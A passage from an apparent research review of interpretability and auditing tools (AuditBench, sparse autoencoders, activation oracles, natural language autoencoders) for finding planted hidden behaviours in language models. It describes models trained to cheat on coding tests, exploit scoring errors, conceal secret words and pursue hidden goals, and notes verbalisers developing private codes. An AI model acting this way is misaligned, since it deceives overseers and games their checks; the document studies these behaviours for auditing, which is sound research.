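|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
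| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Batches of answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the three best tools, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent reads the target model's responses. None of these tools uses the target's internal activity.

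Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, did better. The models easiest to audit were those trained on documents and without KTO. On these, oracles did better than chat alone for eight of the 14 behaviours, and the five tools that use internal activity averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On the models trained with KTO, the same five tools averaged three to four percentage points below chat alone.

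The agent had ten guesses per run, so these success rates are not hit rates. If each successful run contained one correct guess, a success rate of 58.0 per cent corresponds to a hit rate of 5.8 per cent, and the hit rate for chat alone is 3.6 per cent. Some of the other guesses may also have been true, since Llama has quirks that nobody planted. With ten guesses, the agent could also name a planted quirk by luck, because it might list flattery when auditing any chatbot. Running the agent on the unaltered Llama would show how often that happens.

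### Whether the tool's output contained the answer

A tool could fail because its output is uninformative or because the agent uses it badly. To separate these causes, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the outputs without an agent's investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's output and named ten behaviours. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the planted behaviour and marked each piece of output as strong evidence if it revealed the behaviour or pointed close enough for a follow-up to find it. The team then counted the models for which at least a tenth of a tool's output was strong evidence.

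Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which the team call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the agent neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask a model to continue raw text but had to write each prompt itself, it never used the tool. Another reason is that some tools distracted the agent. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

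The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

A judge who knows the answer can see that a feature about programming formats is relevant, but an investigator using a hypothesis generator has to pick it out from a long list of features that seem equally relevant. The same difficulty arose with the planted correlations in the Pile, where the researchers found the right pairs by searching for words such as "Croatian". The agent's success rate is therefore the better measure of discovery.

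For the autoencoder, though, a gap could also come from the difference in prompts. The tests of its output used features from a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received features from 50 prompts, which gave it more material but also more noise.

### How far the result counts against sparse autoencoders

The autoencoder did best on a model that argues against specific laws on AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the batch tools led to 15 each.

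Two things weaken this example. If the autoencoder made no difference to any model, the chance of a gain of seven or more runs would be at most 1 per cent on a given model, but up to 43 per cent on at least one of the 56. The model was also among the 12 that the team used to develop the tools, including to decide how strictly to filter the autoencoder's features, so this success doesn't count as confirmation. However, the features did concern the right subject, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

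The poor overall result may partly reflect the choice of prompts. The agent could not choose which texts to run through the autoencoder. It received the strongest features from 50 general prompts, and a model that behaves oddly only with Anthropic researchers may show nothing unusual on those. But activation oracles used the same 50 prompts and did better, so the prompts can't fully explain the result.

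A more important weakness is that the tool ranked features by how active they were, not by how much their activity differed from the original Llama's. Most strongly active features are probably the same in both models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found its hypotheses by comparing one model with others, but AuditBench did not test an autoencoder used that way. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent that compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning guessed the subject of the training data much better than agents that could only prompt the model.

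A better investigator might also help. In an auditing game, Anthropic had four teams of researchers look for a model's hidden goal, with techniques that included sparse autoencoders and analysis of the training data. Three teams found the goal, but their success can't be credited to the autoencoder alone. When AI agents later repeated the game, they succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that did not include those documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching them.

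Planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones, though it isn't clear which way this biases the result. Fine-tuning on a narrow task tends to leave traces that are easy to read, which should help tools that use internal activity. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that were not planted. Its program, CHIVE, reads 30 answers to each prompt, flags unexpected behaviour, and tests which edits to the prompt change that behaviour. In one case, Google's model Gemma made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names.

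The team then showed Claude Opus 4.8 an answer and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes internal activity in text. None of these did better than a predictor that only read the transcript, across two target models and three families of predictor. The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour but almost never a connection between them, and they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

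This tests explanation more than discovery, because the predictor was given the hypothesis. An autoencoder could do badly on this test and still suggest a new idea. But anyone who uses a feature to support a causal claim needs to run the edit, and after that the feature adds little to the evidence.

AuditBench also used a language model to scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unplanted behaviour. The only reproducible finding was that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. The paper traced this to faulty KTO data. Correcting the data and retraining the models reduced the share of such answers from 66.3 per cent to 0.6 per cent in the worst case. This is a hit at the level of effect, found by reading transcripts.

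### Features that led to a tested claim

Sparse autoencoders and their relatives have still led to some well-tested claims about language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses its features to predict what each layer of the model computes. This lets researchers trace how one feature influences another as the model produces an answer.

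In the rhyming example, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they injected other words as the planned ending in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word about 70 per cent of the time, so the planned word does influence the line.

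To study addition, the team gave the model sums such as 36 + 59. They found one set of features that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 contributes the 5 in 95. The same feature was active in quite different texts, such as a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. Intervening on such features changed the predicted digits as expected.

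When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which was not the method the features showed. Prompting a language model is a strong alternative to sparse autoencoders for generating hypotheses about headlines, but it is less clear that prompting could have produced the correct hypothesis about how the model adds.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) investigated why a model trained on narrow examples of bad behavior, such as bad health advice or insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. The team compared the activity of GPT-4o's features before and after this training, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona"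 feature. Increasing it made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the retrained models behave better.

The feature was also useful as an early warning, because in some models its activation rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the team's behavioural tests found anything wrong.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, got some of the same result with a simpler method. They subtracted a normal model's average activity from a misaligned model's. Removing the resulting direction reduced misbehaviour in other models that had been given different bad training data. Unlike an autoencoder feature, though, a direction found this way doesn't come with a list of texts that activate it, and such a list suggested the idea of a persona. The autoencoder therefore probably added more to the explanation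 of the misbehaviour than to the means of controlling it.

### A difference that training had created

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a less successful search. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together, here a base model and the chat model made from it. Each feature has one activation but a separate pattern for rebuilding each model's activity. If the base model's pattern shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, and a researcher may conclude that chat training created the concept it represents.

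The usual sparsity penalty can produce this result by itself. Suppose a concept has strength $b$ in a model, and its feature has an activation of 1. A pattern of size $d$ leaves an error of $(b-d)^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda d$. The total is smallest when

$$d = \max\left(0,\; b - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model gets a pattern of size 0.75. If the concept has strength 0.2 in the base model, its pattern there has size 0, so it seems unique to the chat model even though both models have it.

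A crosscoder can also represent the same concept with one feature for the chat model and another for the base model. The penalty is no higher than for a single shared feature, so training does little to merge them, and each looks unique to its model.

To detect these artefacts, the team tested whether each supposedly chat-only feature, once rescaled, would help reconstruct the base model's activity. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, many of these features did help, so their concepts were present in both versions. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features, instead of penalising their size, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features included some for refusals and some for false information in a question.

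The team had to test the claim of uniqueness directly to expose the false differences. Checking labels would not have exposed them, because an artefact can still have a clear meaning and an accurate label. Retraining with another random seed would not have helped much either, since the same penalty would create the same kind of error.

### Why these successes give no hit rate

Ten published discoveries could come from 20 attempts or from 2,000. The rhyme, addition and persona studies report the features that led to discoveries, so they show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

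Lindsey and colleagues come closest to giving a hit rate. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. But that figure is a share of prompts, not of hypotheses, and the team judged what was satisfying without setting a criterion in advance.

The number of candidates is clearer in OpenAI's study, because the team steered with 1,000 features. If the team had set a minimum effect in advance, the share of features that met it would have been a hit rate for the claim that a feature influences misbehaviour, but not for the explanation that a persona is responsible, which required someone to read and interpret the texts.

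These studies also searched different models for different things, and their claims passed different tests, so their successes can't be added up. To calculate a hit rate for searches of language models, researchers would need a fixed list of questions and a record of every hypothesis they followed up, including the ones they abandoned.

### Tools that turn internal activity into text

A feature's label describes a whole collection of texts, and the list of features is fixed once training ends. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description each time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns the model's internal activity at one token, $\mathbf{h}$, into a short text $t$. The second, the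 reconstructor, has to recover the activity from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(t) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $R(t)$ is the reconstruction. This is the same kind of loss that a sparse autoencoder has, but with a paragraph of text in the middle in place of a few active features. To keep the text readable, the team first train the verbaliser on summaries written by another language model.

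Their best example of a hypothesis concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian replies. In five conversations, each with a different unexpected language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

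The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirms a specific prediction with evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. To show that these examples caused the behaviour, the team would have to remove them and retrain the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the rhyming study on Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in a description, converted the original and edited versions back into internal activity, and steered the model with the difference between them. This produced the intended change only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

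The auditing game allows a direct comparison with sparse autoencoders. The agents had to find out why a model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA found this in 12 to 15 per cent of runs without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded in under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying reason.

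The NLA had an advantage, though. Both tools were trained on general text, but the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model and so already contained what that model had learned. The sparse autoencoder had to learn its features from text that never mentioned the scoring errors. The NLA mainly helped the agents connect the odd habits they found to a common cause. It did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

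### What the descriptions get wrong

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, included a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by other means.

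Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* is a similar method developed independently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites its result that a description could pick out the right internal activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple probes classified the same activity better. A description with the wrong king's name might identify a passage about a dynasty as well as one with the right name. In artificial tests with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the verbaliser and reconstructor consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on information carried by false wording.

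Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction. That test would detect a code based on word choice, but it would probably miss one based on false statements, since translation preserves them.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on tasks that resemble audits. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to guess a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own internal activity than when it read the text. But the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so giving the text to a stronger model would have been more useful on these questions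 than using an NLA.

Every score improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about historical periods and methods of solving maths problems, though reconstruction kept improving.

NLAs also take far more compute to run. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens. A sparse autoencoder computes all its features at a token in one step. A researcher could use a sparse autoencoder to screen a large collection, then use an NLA to examine the passages that look unusual.

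Other researchers are working on the reference problem and the amount of computation required. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between an original model and a version trained to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models they tested. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers using a single linear calculation for each layer. The new version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one.

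None of these tools has a hit rate for discovery that can be compared with HypotheSAEs' 45 out of 60. The auditing game measured how often agents found one planted answer in one model. A fairer comparison would give the same unexplained behaviours to an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a language model that reads only transcripts, then count how many of each one's explanations pass an experimental test. CHIVE could supply the behaviours and run the experiments.

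Jack Lindsey, who also led the rhyme study, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into readable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which Lindsey argues makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly. The team also increasingly has to investigate why a model did something harmful.
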